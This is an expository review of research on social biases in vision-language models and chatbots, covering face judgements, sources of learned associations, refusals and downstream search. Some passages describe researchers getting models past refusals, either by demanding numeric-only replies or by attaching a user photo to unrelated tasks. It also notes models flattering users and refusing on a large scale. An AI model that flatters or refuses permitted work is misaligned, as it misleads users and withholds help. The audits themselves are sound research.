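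The correlation for trustworthiness seems to have risen because, from the additional pairs, the models learned more about the word than about faces. The correlation for happiness hardly changed between 400 million and 2 billion pairs, so the models could already recognise a smile after training on the smaller dataset. Better vision is therefore unlikely to explain the rise for trustworthiness. "Trustworthy" and "devious" are probably rare in captions, and 400 million pairs may contain too few examples of them. This is indirect evidence that captions matter, since the larger dataset also contained more images.

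### Do people agree because of captions or visible cues?

The best predictor of a model's agreement with people was how much people agreed with one another. Across the 34 attributes, the two correlated at 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the model family. In a regression on the 27 models, human agreement mattered far more than dataset size, and neither encoder size nor training length had a detectable effect. Wolfe and colleagues infer that models learn a bias better when the people who produced the training data share it more consistently.

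Captions could produce this pattern, because people who agree about a kind of face will describe it in similar words. But people also agree more easily about things they can see. Happiness, gender and age had the highest correlations with human ratings, and all three have obvious visible signs. An image encoder could represent a smile well even if caption writers described it inconsistently.

Some of the link between human agreement and model performance is also statistical and would appear however the models had learned. When raters disagree more, their average rating contains more noise, which no model can predict. If half the variation in the average ratings is noise, even a model that has learned the impression perfectly can reach a correlation of only about 0.71.

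Race is an exception. Skin colour is visible and people agree about it, but the models did worse on "Black", "White" and skin colour than human agreement would predict. After training on 2 billion image-text pairs, their average correlations were 0.41, 0.00 and 0.36 respectively, so visible cues and human agreement were evidently not enough. One possible explanation is that captions seldom mention that someone is White. The test may also be partly responsible, because it contrasted "White" with "a photo of someone", which CLIP already tends to match with White faces. But the skin colour test contrasted dark with light, and the models still did poorly.

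Visible cues affect some judgements. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) generated 500 faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one attribute at a time. It found that a few visual cues drive most of the social biases of multimodal language models. Other researchers have used synthetic faces with controlled lighting and expression for the same purpose. Such experiments can identify the cue a model uses, but not how the model came to associate it with a trait.

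CLIP may not use the same cues as people. People tended to rate trustworthy-looking faces as cute too, while the CLIP model that Wolfe and colleagues examined for this tended to associate trustworthiness with looking smart and happy. The model may have learned the word "trustworthy" from pictures of professionals advertising their services, but nobody has checked the captions to find out.

The results also depend on how the test is worded. In *Understanding Human-Like Biases in VLMs via Subjective Face Analytics*, Roygaga and Bharati tested six contrastive models on pairs of faces and counted how often the models and the human raters favoured the same face. Guessing would give 50%. With the prompt "a photo of a trustworthy face", agreement ranged from 33% to 58% across the models and three sets of faces. With captions that a multimodal language model wrote about the trait for each face, agreement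 rose to between 63% and 79%.

Roygaga and Bharati interpret the improvement as a benefit of context. But the language model was given the faces before it wrote the captions, so the captions could contain its own impressions. A contrastive model would then score well just by matching a description of a warm smile with the right photograph. The results with the plain prompt are better evidence of what the contrastive models had learned, and they indicate that the models had learned very little about trustworthiness.

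### Chatbots that overrate attractiveness

Chatbots agree with people more closely about attractiveness than CLIP does, at least about who is more attractive than whom. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 to rate 102 photographs of real faces with neutral expressions. The scale ran from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7 (much more attractive than average). They compared the answers with existing ratings by 2,513 people. (The researchers work for Qoves, a company that sells beauty advice.)

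The models gave the faces an average rating of 4.71, and people gave them 3.02. GPT was closest to people at 4.41, and Grok was furthest at 5.21. No model gave any face the lowest rating. The human ratings aren't obviously the right standard, though. A rating of 4 means "average", so people rated these faces about one point below average, while the models rated them 0.7 points above.

The models' ranking of the faces was much more human-like. For three of the models, the rank correlation with the average human rating was around 0.75, and for Grok it was 0.58. A typical person's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average of everyone else's. This comparison favours the models, because Grandas and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over 6 to 41 runs, whereas each person rated a face only once.

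Grandas and colleagues suggest three reasons for the high ratings. Training on human feedback may have taught the models to give flattering answers. Safety measures may discourage unkind answers, and some models refused to rate faces until the researchers added an instruction to reply only with a number. The models' standard for an average face may also be different, because they learned from many casual, badly lit pictures, while the test used studio photographs. The study did not test any of these explanations.

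Captions could also raise the ratings, because people are more likely to call someone beautiful than ugly in a caption, but training after the image-text stage fits the results better. Captions about women are more positive than captions about men, so if compliments in captions were the main cause, we would expect the models to rate women especially highly. But people rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, while the models rated them only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. If this gap were smaller only because the models used less of the scale, their ratings would also fall less steeply with age than people's did, but in three of the four models they fell about as steeply. Later training may discourage differences between men and women but not between ages, which would explain both results.

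The order of the faces is therefore more informative about pretraining than the average rating. Grandas and colleagues believe it reflects the words that accompanied similar faces on the web. They tested only finished commercial models, whose training data are secret, so their results cannot distinguish this from learning about faces in other ways. (*Beauty and the Bias* (2025) examines whether attractiveness also influences the decisions of such models.)

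### Associations in models trained without captions

Steed and Caliskan's two models learned from the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, without captions or labels. One, iGPT, learned to predict each pixel from the pixels before it. The other, SimCLRv2, learned through contrastive training to match two altered versions of the same photograph, rather than an image and its caption.

Because these models cannot process words, Steed and Caliskan used pictures instead, such as sunsets for pleasant things and morgues for unpleasant ones. They ran 15 tests of associations documented in people and found eight of them in at least one model, using a lenient threshold for significance (*p* below 0.1). The table shows the effect size *d* for five of the tests. A positive number means the model's association had the same direction as people's.

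| Association | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Men with career, women with family | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Arab Muslims with unpleasant, other people with pleasant | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| European Americans with pleasant, African Americans with unpleasant | −0.62 | −0.57 |

The results in the last row were not significant, but the test had only six pictures of each group. In another test, both models associated White people with tools and Black people with weapons.

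The link between men and careers is the result most relevant to whether a model needs captions. Steed and Caliskan used only family pictures with equal numbers of men and women, so the link can't be due to the family pictures showing more women. They cite earlier research which found that, in image collections, men appeared more often with suits and ties, and women with flowers and in casual settings. A model could learn such connections without captions.

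Human language still played a part in the test. Steed and Caliskan found many of the pictures by searching Google for words like "office", and the search engine may have returned stereotypical examples. If so, the models only had to detect that certain pictures look alike.

Sometimes a model's biases resemble human ones for trivial reasons. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning visual models*, ran 39 such tests on 11 models and on an untrained network with random settings. The untrained network also appeared to have many human biases. The researchers retested 13 of these after randomly rearranging the pixels in the pictures of the groups or objects concerned, and 11 remained even though the pictures now had nothing recognisable in them, only the same mix of brightness and colour.

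Pictures of pleasant things tend to be brighter than pictures of unpleasant things, and light skin is brighter than dark skin. The test can therefore show an apparent racial bias in a network that has learned nothing. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) links many of the skin-tone and weight associations in a network's early layers to features such as brightness. Skin tone (1.26) and weight (1.67) were two of the largest effects Steed and Caliskan found in iGPT, so neither is good evidence of a learned stereotype.

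The training task does make a difference, however. Sirotkin and colleagues' 11 models had the same network design and learned from the same images, but their training tasks varied. At a threshold of *p* below 0.01, a model that had learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated showed no biases, while the contrastive models showed 8 to 12. Such large differences would be surprising if the test pictures alone produced the results. But some training tasks may make a network more sensitive to brightness, so we can't tell from the count how many of the biases are social.

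### Predicting how people feel about a picture

*The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, avoids some of these problems by using hundreds of rated pictures. It tested whether 180 models contain enough information to predict people's feelings about images. The main collection, OASIS, has 900 pictures of people, animals, objects and scenes, which people had rated for how pleasant, arousing and beautiful they were. A second collection has beauty ratings for faces, landscapes, buildings and art.

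The researchers fed each picture to a model and recorded the activity in every layer. They then fitted a readout, a formula that predicts the average human rating from a weighted sum of the recorded numbers. To test it, they fitted the weights to all the pictures but one, predicted the rating of that one, and repeated this for every picture.

The measure of success takes into account that people disagree:

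$$\text{share of explainable variance} = \frac{r^2}{r_{\text{split}}^2}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and $r_{\text{split}}$ is the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the raters, adjusted for the smaller size of each half. For beauty in OASIS, for instance, models trained to recognise objects had an average *r* of 0.746 and $r_{\text{split}}$ was 0.989, so the share is about 0.57.

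| Model | Pretraining data | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Best purely visual model | 14 million images with category labels | 72.9% |
| Best visual model without labels | 1 billion images | 68.8% |
| Best CLIP model | 400 million image-text pairs | 87.0% |

The difference between the two visual models was not statistically significant, so even category names seem unnecessary. Training was still essential. Each of 72 object-recognition models did better than an untrained copy of itself, so brightness and other simple properties of the pictures cannot account for most of the result.

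The gap of 14 percentage points between CLIP and the best visual model may not come from captions alone, because CLIP also learned from many more images. For a fairer test, Conwell and colleagues compared models that Facebook had trained on the same 15 million images, either with captions or without. Captions added 4.1 percentage points for the small encoder and 4.6 for the large one, but made no significant difference for the medium one. Models that combined both kinds of training did better than those that used either kind alone. OpenAI's large CLIP model was still 12 points ahead of the best of these, probably in part because its training data was larger and more varied.

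Conwell and colleagues also point out that captions can express feelings. A model trained to match many sunsets with the word "beautiful" has been trained on something close to ratings. Their comparison cannot separate this effect from other benefits of language, such as more precise names for what a picture shows.

### What the fitted readout contributes

The purely visual model behind the 73% figure supplied only features, and the readout learned from human ratings which features go with beauty. If someone reversed the ratings, so that the ugliest pictures had the highest scores, the same procedure would predict the reversed ratings exactly as well, because nothing in the visual model determines which end of the scale is beautiful. The figure therefore does not mean that the model holds 73% of people's feelings about pictures.

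The readout also doesn't uncover a general concept of beauty. Object-recognition models predicted the beauty of faces with an average correlation of 0.88. But when Conwell and colleagues tested a readout fitted to faces on the pictures in OASIS, the correlation dropped to about 0.06. A readout fitted to landscapes reached 0.31. The weights fitted to faces had apparently captured details specific to faces.

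CLIP can tell pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones without a readout fitted to human ratings. To check their method, Wolfe and colleagues scored the OASIS pictures with OpenAI's nine CLIP models, subtracting each picture's similarity to "a photo of something bad" from its similarity to "a photo of something good". The scores' correlation with people's ratings of pleasantness was between 0.67 and 0.78. Conwell and colleagues' object-recognition models averaged 0.66 on the same ratings, even though their readout had been fitted to hundreds of human judgements. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of correlation.

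Text alone worked less well for beauty (0.40 to 0.68, against an average of 0.75 for the fitted readouts) and for arousal (0.21 to 0.53, against 0.69). CLIP's captions seem to have connected images with "good" and "bad" more reliably than with words for beauty and arousal, or the prompts for those two ratings were worse.

### Which associations need language?

A model probably doesn't need captions to learn associations between things that look alike or often appear together in photographs. It can learn from images alone that suits go with offices, and if men wear most of the suits, this may be enough to link men with careers. Captions could strengthen the link, but removing gendered words from them might not eliminate it.

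An image-only model may represent a smile, a wrinkle or a raised eyebrow in detail, but something else has to connect these features with a trait word such as "trustworthy". People made this connection by choosing the pictures in Steed and Caliskan's tests, and by rating pictures in Conwell and colleagues' study. In CLIP, it must come from the captions, because the text encoder learned only from them.

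A model could associate "trustworthy" with smiling faces even if those captions never call anyone's face trustworthy. This could happen because the word appears in captions similar to those containing "friendly" or "professional", just as a model could associate "phlebotomist" with women through "nurse".

To learn attractiveness, a model probably needs both visual features and human judgements or words. Visual features alone contain most of the information required to rank faces, but only judgements or words can determine which faces rank first. Compliments are common in captions, which may be why CLIP learned a fairly human-like ranking for attractiveness from 400 million image-text pairs, even though it learned almost nothing about trustworthiness.

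## Could the language model, later training or the test itself be the source?

CLIP could connect faces with words only through its captions, but a multimodal language model could have learned to associate nurses with women from text, before it was trained on any images. Developers later train the combined system to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, which may hide or change an association. The test could also create a difference between groups, for example if the men in its photographs wear suits more often than the women.

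### Associations learned from text

Researchers tried to separate language from vision before OpenAI released CLIP. *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (2020) examines VisualBERT and ViLBERT, two models that process an image and its caption together. It compares their associations for pictures that support a stereotype and pictures that contradict it. Most of the differences were not significant, and the paper concludes that the biases come mainly from language.

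For the published version, Ross, Katz and Barbu (2021) added two models and a more direct test. They hid either the relevant words, such as names and career terms, or the people in the pictures, and measured how much of each association remained. ViLBERT's link between men and careers had an effect size of 1.00 with the words hidden and 0.87 with the people hidden. Ross and colleagues now concluded that both language and vision contribute, but that language contributes more.

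Their results for gender don't clearly favour language. The test was possible on three of the models, which makes 18 gender tests. Eight were significant with the words hidden, and eight with the people hidden. The method may also favour language, because the embeddings came from the models' text outputs.

Pictures that contradicted a stereotype had little consistent effect. One version of the career test paired words for women only with pictures of women, half of the pictures related to careers and half to family. ViLBERT's effect size was 1.09, about the same as with pictures of both sexes (1.04), but in another model, LXMERT, the effect size fell from 0.55 to −0.20.

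Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) ran a much larger study on modern multimodal language models, *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*. They showed models the same person in different religious, national and economic settings, such as a church or a mosque, and asked what moral, ethical and political values the person was likely to hold. They collected 4.8 million answers, mainly from six models, and used another model to sort the values into categories such as loyalty and authority. For three of these categories, Howard and colleagues compared the models' rankings of the settings with the rankings of the corresponding groups of people in international surveys.

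When the image was replaced with a sentence naming the setting, the rank correlation between Qwen2.5-VL's answers and the surveys on religion fell from 0.41 to 0.04. Results for income also depended strongly on the image. For nationality, the match with the surveys sometimes improved without the image, so the name of the country seems to provide most of the information. This may be partly because a street reveals a country less clearly than a mosque reveals a religion. The correlations measure only agreement with the surveys, so a model without an image could still treat religions very differently, in ways that do not match what people report.

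All six models wrongly attributed more authority-related values to people in richer settings. In the World Values Survey, people with lower incomes support authority more, for instance by expressing more confidence in the army and the police. For the four models that gave usable answers without images, the average correlation with the survey was −0.18 without images and −0.54 with them. Howard and colleagues interpret this as an association that the models learned mainly from text and that images amplify.

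"Mainly" is hard to justify, because two-thirds of the average effect disappeared when the image was removed. Much of that drop came from one model, Molmo, whose correlation rose to 0.46. The other three still averaged about −0.4, so text alone was enough to produce the error in most of them. Each correlation is also based on the ranking of just three income levels, and a random ranking of three gives a negative correlation half the time. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the correlation was negative in 33 of 36 combinations of model and depicted race.

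Images can also change which groups a model favours. *VIGNETTE* (2025) compares Llama-3.2's choices between people of different nationalities and ethnicities with and without pictures. The model chose British, Scottish and Hispanic people more often with pictures, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people more often without them. If the language model's associations with these groups' names were the only influence, adding pictures should not have changed the choices in this way.

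### The same photograph with a different prompt

When the picture stays the same and only the prompt changes, the text clearly causes the difference in the descriptions. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, asked 15 models to describe 200 synthetic pictures of people. They used one neutral prompt, and in nine others they asked the model to consider that the person might have a certain kind of disability. In one example, the description from the neutral prompt was of a person working in a tidy, calm office. When the prompt mentioned mental health, the same person was described as seeming "withdrawn and tense", with lighting that suggested emotional strain.

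A language model checked each description for claims that the picture did not support and that were missing from the neutral version. The share of descriptions with such claims ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 94.3% for Gemma-3-4B. Panda and colleagues suggest that what the models have learned from language overrides the visual evidence.

This explanation is plausible, but the audit was unlikely to support any other, because only the prompts mentioned a disability and so the pictures could not have caused the difference. The instruction to consider a disability may also have encouraged speculation, since a description of only the visible scene would seem to ignore that instruction. A test using pictures with visible signs of disability, such as a hearing aid, would show whether pictures have a similar effect.

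### The trigger and the source

These experiments show which input triggers an association in the finished model, but not where the model learned it. Suppose a model describes a man as devout when a photograph shows him in a mosque. The image encoder may only have recognised the mosque, and the language model may have learned from books and websites to connect mosques with devout people. Removing the photograph would then remove the effect, even though the association came from text.

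Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and attribute an association to the language model's earlier text training when it came from image-text pairs. Developers often continue to train the language model on images and text together, as they did for LLaVA. If it then describes nurses as women when given only text, it may have learned this from captions. To separate the two sources, researchers would have to compare the language model before and after this training.

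The same problem affects *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025), which studies models that can both read and generate images. It examines whether bias in the generated images comes from the image encoder. The encoder seemed to preserve the gender and race of the faces it received, and a prompt for an "Asian professor" almost always produced an image of an Asian professor. The paper concludes that the encoder is an unlikely source of the bias.

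This is good evidence that the model can draw professors of different races when told to, so something other than inability must determine whom it draws by default. But the language model in such a system produces the codes that the picture is made from, and it must have learned to do this from images. Ruling out the encoder therefore doesn't rule out the image-text pairs.

### Refusals can hide an association

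Many models now refuse to guess a stranger's job or character. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts from four existing bias tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100% of them and GPT-5 refused 49 to 97%. Refusals were also common in models with downloadable weights, such as Gemma3-27B (41 to 86%). Howard and colleagues had to study the newer Gemma-4-31B separately because it refused to answer more than 90% of their questions about people's values.

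To avoid refusals, Hirota and colleagues attached a photograph as if it showed the user and then asked for something unrelated to it, such as a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of technical terms or answers to exam questions. No model refused, so they could compare the answers for users of different genders and races.

The stories still contained stereotypes. GPT-4o, for example, wrote about a mechanic for a male user and a nurse for a female one. On a scale from 0 (no difference between groups) to 100, the gender score for stories was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for InternVL3.5-14B, the highest of the 20 models. Chance differences between the stories can only raise the score, so it is more useful for comparing models than for judging how biased any one model is.

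A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an association. But the stories don't show where an association came from. A model might use the photograph only to judge that the user appears to be a man, make the main character a man too, and then choose "mechanic" because it has learned from text to associate that job with men.

The four commercial models had lower average scores for stories than the 16 others (19.0 against 29.3), but Hirota and colleagues found that safety training alone does not explain the gap. The developers of Gemma3 reported safety measures, yet Gemma3-12B had a gender score of 42.7. LLaVA-OneVision, whose developers reported none, scored 21.4, below GPT-4o's 26.3. Hirota and colleagues suggest that companies may reduce bias by continuing to monitor and improve their models after release, but they did not test this. Differences in the pretraining data could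 also explain the commercial models' lower scores.

### Changing the answers without changing what the model learned

The disability audit has the clearest evidence that a model's answers can improve while its associations stay the same. When Panda and colleagues instructed the models not to speculate, the share of descriptions with unsupported claims fell from 94.3% to 31.9% for Gemma-3-4B and from 45.1% to zero for GPT-4o-Mini. Prompt instructions don't change what a model learned in training, so the original associations must still have been there.

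They also used 1,045 photographs to train two small models to prefer neutral descriptions to speculative ones. The training reduced speculation more than the instructions did and eliminated the stereotypes that the judge could detect. Training changes the model, but a test of its answers can't show whether the training removed the association or only taught the model not to express it.

Refusals may explain some low scores in the audit, but not all of them. GPT-4o fully or partly declined to describe the person in 41.7% of cases with a disability prompt. Even if none of those answers contained unsupported claims, the rate of such claims among the rest would be less than 5%, still far below the rate for most other models.

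Safety training may also work better for text than for images. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, tested 23 models on questions they didn't have enough information to answer. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them is the secretary. The models correctly answered "unknown" 79% of the time on average when text described the people, but only 50% when a picture showed them.

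Seven of the models identified the relevant attribute, such as which person was older, with 90 to 95% accuracy, so misreading the pictures was not the problem. One of them, LLaVA-OneVision, identified it 93% of the time but answered "unknown" to only 8% of the questions about the pictures. Developers may have mostly used written examples to teach their models to avoid stereotypes. The text questions have also been public since 2022, so some models may have learned the right answers in training. Either would produce a gap between text and image results even if the underlying associations were the same.

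### Does a stable bias profile point to the image encoder?

The models in Melange most often gave neutral answers about race and religion, and least often about age and appearance. Rezaei and colleagues found that this order was stable across model sizes within the same family. They infer that it reflects the family's image encoder and its alignment procedure, the training that connects images with language and shapes the answers.

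The inference is weak because models in a family usually share much more than an encoder. They tend to have related language models, similar image-text pairs and similar later training, and any of these could produce a stable profile. The order was also much the same across all 23 models, including those from different developers, so it can't be due to something specific to one family's encoder. It may arise because developers train their models more carefully to avoid stereotypes about race and religion than stereotypes about age.

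Rezaei and colleagues also write that the gap between text and images depends more on model family than on size, but their results show large differences within each of the four families that have more than one model.

| Family | Models | Smallest drop in neutral answers (percentage points) | Largest drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4 | 9.8 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 5 | 12.1 | 33.6 |
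| Qwen3.6 | 2 | 13.7 | 41.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 7 | 13.2 | 52.5 |

The InternVL3.5 models alone cover almost the entire range of the 23 models, from 9.8 to 52.5 points. A model's family is therefore a poor predictor of how much the switch to images will affect it.

The two Qwen3.6 models come from the same developer and release, but one had a drop three times as large as the other's. Rezaei and colleagues attribute the larger drop to that model's design, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. But the InternVL3.5 model with this design had the smallest drop in its family. The cause is unknown, and the encoder is only one candidate.

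### When the photographs differ in more than race or gender

Two sets of photographs meant to represent different groups usually differ in other ways too. If the women in a test smile more often than the men, a model that responds to smiles will seem to have a gender bias. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* measures this problem in one version of CLIP. It uses 18,000 synthetic faces that vary in race, gender, age, smile, lighting and head position, with one attribute changing at a time. Each face's score is its similarity to a description such as "a photo of a friendly person", minus its similarity to the same phrase without the adjective.

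Changing the smile affected the scores more than changing the age did, and changing the lighting affected them about as much as age. The largest differences were between individual faces of the same race and gender, so a small set of photographs can show a difference between groups because of who happens to be in it.

Lighting and smiles distort a test in different ways, as these invented similarities illustrate.

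| Photograph | Similarity to "friendly" | Similarity to "hostile" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even lighting, neutral face | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Unusual lighting, neutral face | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Even lighting, smiling face | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Unusual lighting makes the face less similar to both words. An embedding association test subtracts one similarity from the other, so it would not show a difference, though a test that used only "friendly" would. A smile moves the two similarities in opposite directions, so subtraction can't remove its effect. The synthetic faces showed much the same pattern. Lighting raised or lowered the scores for positive and negative traits together (correlation 0.93), while smiles made positive traits fit better and negative traits fit worse.

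Facial expression can even reverse a group's ranking. Black women's faces had the lowest competence scores among the least smiling faces but the highest among those with the broadest smiles. Two tests that use different photographs could therefore give opposite results for the same model.

Uncontrolled photographs can also hide a bias. The groups' scores were clearly separate for the synthetic faces but overlapped much more in FairFace and another collection of real photographs, where expression and lighting vary freely. The synthetic faces are not perfectly controlled either, since brightness differed slightly between the groups.

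### Editing only the face

For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. They used an image generator to make ten versions of each, one for each combination of five races and two genders, changing the face but keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. They then tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

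The differences between groups remained. When the models had to choose which of two versions earned more, they tended to pick the man, and they rarely picked Black women. When asked whom they would feel safer approaching, they tended to pick the woman. In another task, the models recommended a salary based on a photograph and a short biography. Changing only the face changed the recommendation, especially for chief executives, though the size and direction of the effect varied with the model and the occupation.

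Clothes and backgrounds still matter. Chen and colleagues compared Gemini's answers about the edited pictures with its answers about VisBias, a collection of ordinary photographs. They used a score that is 0 when a group's answers have the same distribution as everyone's. For estimated salaries, the score for Middle Eastern people was 25.8 in VisBias but only 2.1 in the edited pictures, and the score for Black people was 19.4 in VisBias and 3.9 in the edited pictures. But for estimated education, the score for Black people was lower in VisBias (2.5) than in the edited pictures (4.9). The two collections show different people, so context may not explain the whole difference, but it can evidently exaggerate or hide a bias.

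An image generator can introduce stereotypes of its own, for example by making one group look older or less cheerful. Chen and colleagues checked for changes in expression and other flaws and found that their main results held. The study used only eight original photographs per occupation, so the exact numbers may not apply to other pictures. But the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain all the differences, because every group appeared in the same ones.

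### How the question changes the answer

Chen and colleagues also found that the form of a question can reverse a bias. When GPT-5 compared two versions of a photograph, it tended to choose the man as more educated, but when it saw one picture at a time and chose a level of education from a list, it gave women higher levels on average. The faces were the same in both cases, so whether GPT-5 associates men with education depends on the form of the question.

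Small changes in wording also affect results from embeddings. Ross and colleagues measured the link between men and careers in the model VL-BERT and found an effect size of 1.61 for single words, −0.02 for whole sentences and 0.46 for words within sentences. A researcher using only one of these methods could report a very strong association or none.

Scoring errors can also hide stereotypes. Melange includes two questions about each situation, for example "Who was the secretary?" and "Who was the board chair?" A model might always choose the woman as the secretary and the man as the chair. If the scoring counts only "the woman" as the stereotypical answer, that model seems to follow the stereotype half the time, as if it were guessing. Scored this way, the models' non-neutral answers matched stereotypes 49.6% of the time. When Rezaei and colleagues took into account which question was asked,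 the figure rose to 77%.

Random variation can also look like bias. Howard and colleagues measured how much a model's list of values changed when the same person appeared in a different setting. LLaVA-1.6 had the highest scores in most comparisons, but its answers varied a lot anyway, and at least 98% of its apparent sensitivity also occurred when the setting stayed the same. For Qwen2.5-VL, almost all the variation came from the setting.

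### What outsiders cannot check

Better tests can rule out bad lighting and misleading questions as explanations, but they can't show what a model learned from. Hirota and colleagues note that they could not isolate the effects of training data and later training because developers had disclosed too little about most of the 20 models.

Outsiders can't see the pretraining data of GPT-5 or Claude, so they can't count how often the word "nurse" accompanied pictures of women, as Girrbach and colleagues could for LAION-400M. Outsiders also can't tell whether the developers balanced or rewrote the captions, or whether the training data included the test questions. And they don't have access to the versions from before the model learned from images, or before its safety training, so they can't see when an association appeared or whether it weakened.

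Researchers who can't examine a model's training data can still change a face or a prompt and compare the answers. This can show that GPT-5 recommends different salaries for different faces, but not whether it learned to do so from captions, other text or people's ratings of its answers. If a model's weights are downloadable, researchers can also examine its internal workings and train it further, but they can't use the weights to count the captions it was trained on. Sixteen of the 20 models that Hirota and colleagues tested have downloadable weights, but the training data for most of those 16 are as hard to examine as the data for the commercial models.

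## Do associations learned in pretraining reach downstream judgements?

An association in a model's embeddings matters to people only if it affects a downstream judgement, such as a search ranking or an answer about a photograph. This can happen when someone uses the pretrained embeddings directly, without further training, for instance to rank photographs by their similarity to the word "nurse". It can also happen when developers build a new system on the pretrained model, as LLaVA's developers did with CLIP's image encoder. Training the new system could preserve the association or replace it.

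### Searching with pretrained embeddings

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied direct use in two of OpenAI's CLIP models and in Salesforce's BLIP-2. One experiment used 1,000 face images for each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. They first gave each image an intrinsic score, which measured how much closer it was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 words closest to the image from a list of about 20,000, and averaged people's ratings of how pleasant those words are.

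Images with a more positive intrinsic score also retrieved more pleasant words, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Other experiments retrieved images instead of words, or measured which groups the models associated with pleasant and unpleasant content. The average correlation across all 114 analyses was 0.83. Forty-two of these were basic checks, such as whether a pleasant photograph retrieves pleasant words. Without these checks, the four experiments on bias still averaged 0.82.

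The high correlation is somewhat expected, because both measures come from the same cosine similarities. The intrinsic score uses an image's similarity to 50 words, and the search uses its similarity to all 20,000. An image that is closer to "joyful" than to "awful" will usually be closer to other pleasant words too. Ghate and colleagues argue that the connection isn't trivial, because its strength differed between groups. At the least, their result shows that a short embedding association test can predict the outcome of a much larger search.

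The correlations also compare images within a group. A high correlation for Black women means that the model retrieves less pleasant words for some Black women than for others, not that it retrieves less pleasant words for Black women than for White women. The average intrinsic scores are better evidence of differences between groups. They were −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, about 0.45 for White women and White men, and 1.21 for Asian women. These scores are standardised, so they show how the groups compare but not how large the differences are. Since the intrinsic scores predict the search results well, the groups probably rank in a similar order in the search results.

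Ghate and colleagues explain the varying strength of the correlations in two ways. When BLIP-2 searched for faces that matched the name of a group, the correlation was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. They suggest this is because people rarely mention that a woman is White. When the model searched for pleasant and unpleasant pictures instead, the correlation was 0.86 for White women, 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. They attribute the lower figures to the rarity of those terms. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could account for almost any pattern. The supporting word counts also come from books, not captions.

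They also conclude that bias propagates more strongly in larger models. This rests mainly on two CLIP models, with about 150 million and 430 million parameters. For images of White women, for example, the correlation was 0.78 in the smaller model and 0.88 in the larger one. Two models are too few to establish a trend. A higher correlation means that the intrinsic score predicts the search results better, not that the results are more biased. The correlation may be higher only because the larger model's similarities contain less noise.

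### Grading captions with CLIP

Developers also use CLIP to grade captions. CLIPScore rates a caption by its similarity to the image, and developers use it to compare captioning systems and sometimes to train them. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIPScore and four other automatic graders by changing a word in a caption while keeping the photograph the same.

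Adding "African" to a simple caption like "There is a bed" lowered its CLIPScore by about 7%, while adding "American" or "European" raised it by about 1%. Human-written captions with "African" also scored about 5% lower than matched versions with "American" or "European". The other graders ranked the words in the same order, but the effect was smaller for most of them.

CLIPScore penalises "African bed" more than "American bed", whereas a grader that penalised every detail the picture doesn't confirm would penalise both equally. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the penalty depends on the particular word. They also found that words closer to negative adjectives in CLIP's text embeddings tended to lower the score more (correlation about 0.7), which suggests that CLIP associates "African" with unpleasant things.

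CLIP may instead have learned which words usually go with which pictures. The 7% figure comes from MSCOCO photographs, and Wang and Russakovsky (2023) note in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that most of these come from the Global North. A bed in such a photograph is more likely to be American than African, so the lower score could be a reasonable guess. If this were the whole explanation, "African" should not lower the score of a photograph taken in Africa, but Agarwal and colleagues did not report such a test. Pleasantness doesn't explain all the changes in score, since "expensive" lowered the score by about 6% and "cheap" raised it by 2%.

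CLIPScore is also sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with society, such as turning the pictures upside down, which raised the scores by 6 to 8%. But even small effects can matter when two captioning systems are almost equally good. For systems whose average CLIPScores differed by 0.7%, changing the cultural words reversed their ranking in about 16% of comparisons.

### Who appears in a search for doctors?

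*Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used four CLIP models to search the FairFace photographs for 33 healthcare occupations, with prompts like "Photo of a dentist", and counted who appeared in the top 100 results. OpenAI trained two of the models, and the other two were trained on LAION-2B.

Men made up no more than 10% of the results for "nurse" in any model, and an average of 82% for "cardiologist". For some other occupations, the results differed widely between models. The results for "dermatologist" were 78% and 81% male in two models but 24% and 13% male in the other two. A strong stereotype can therefore appear in every model, while results for a less stereotyped job may depend on which model someone uses.

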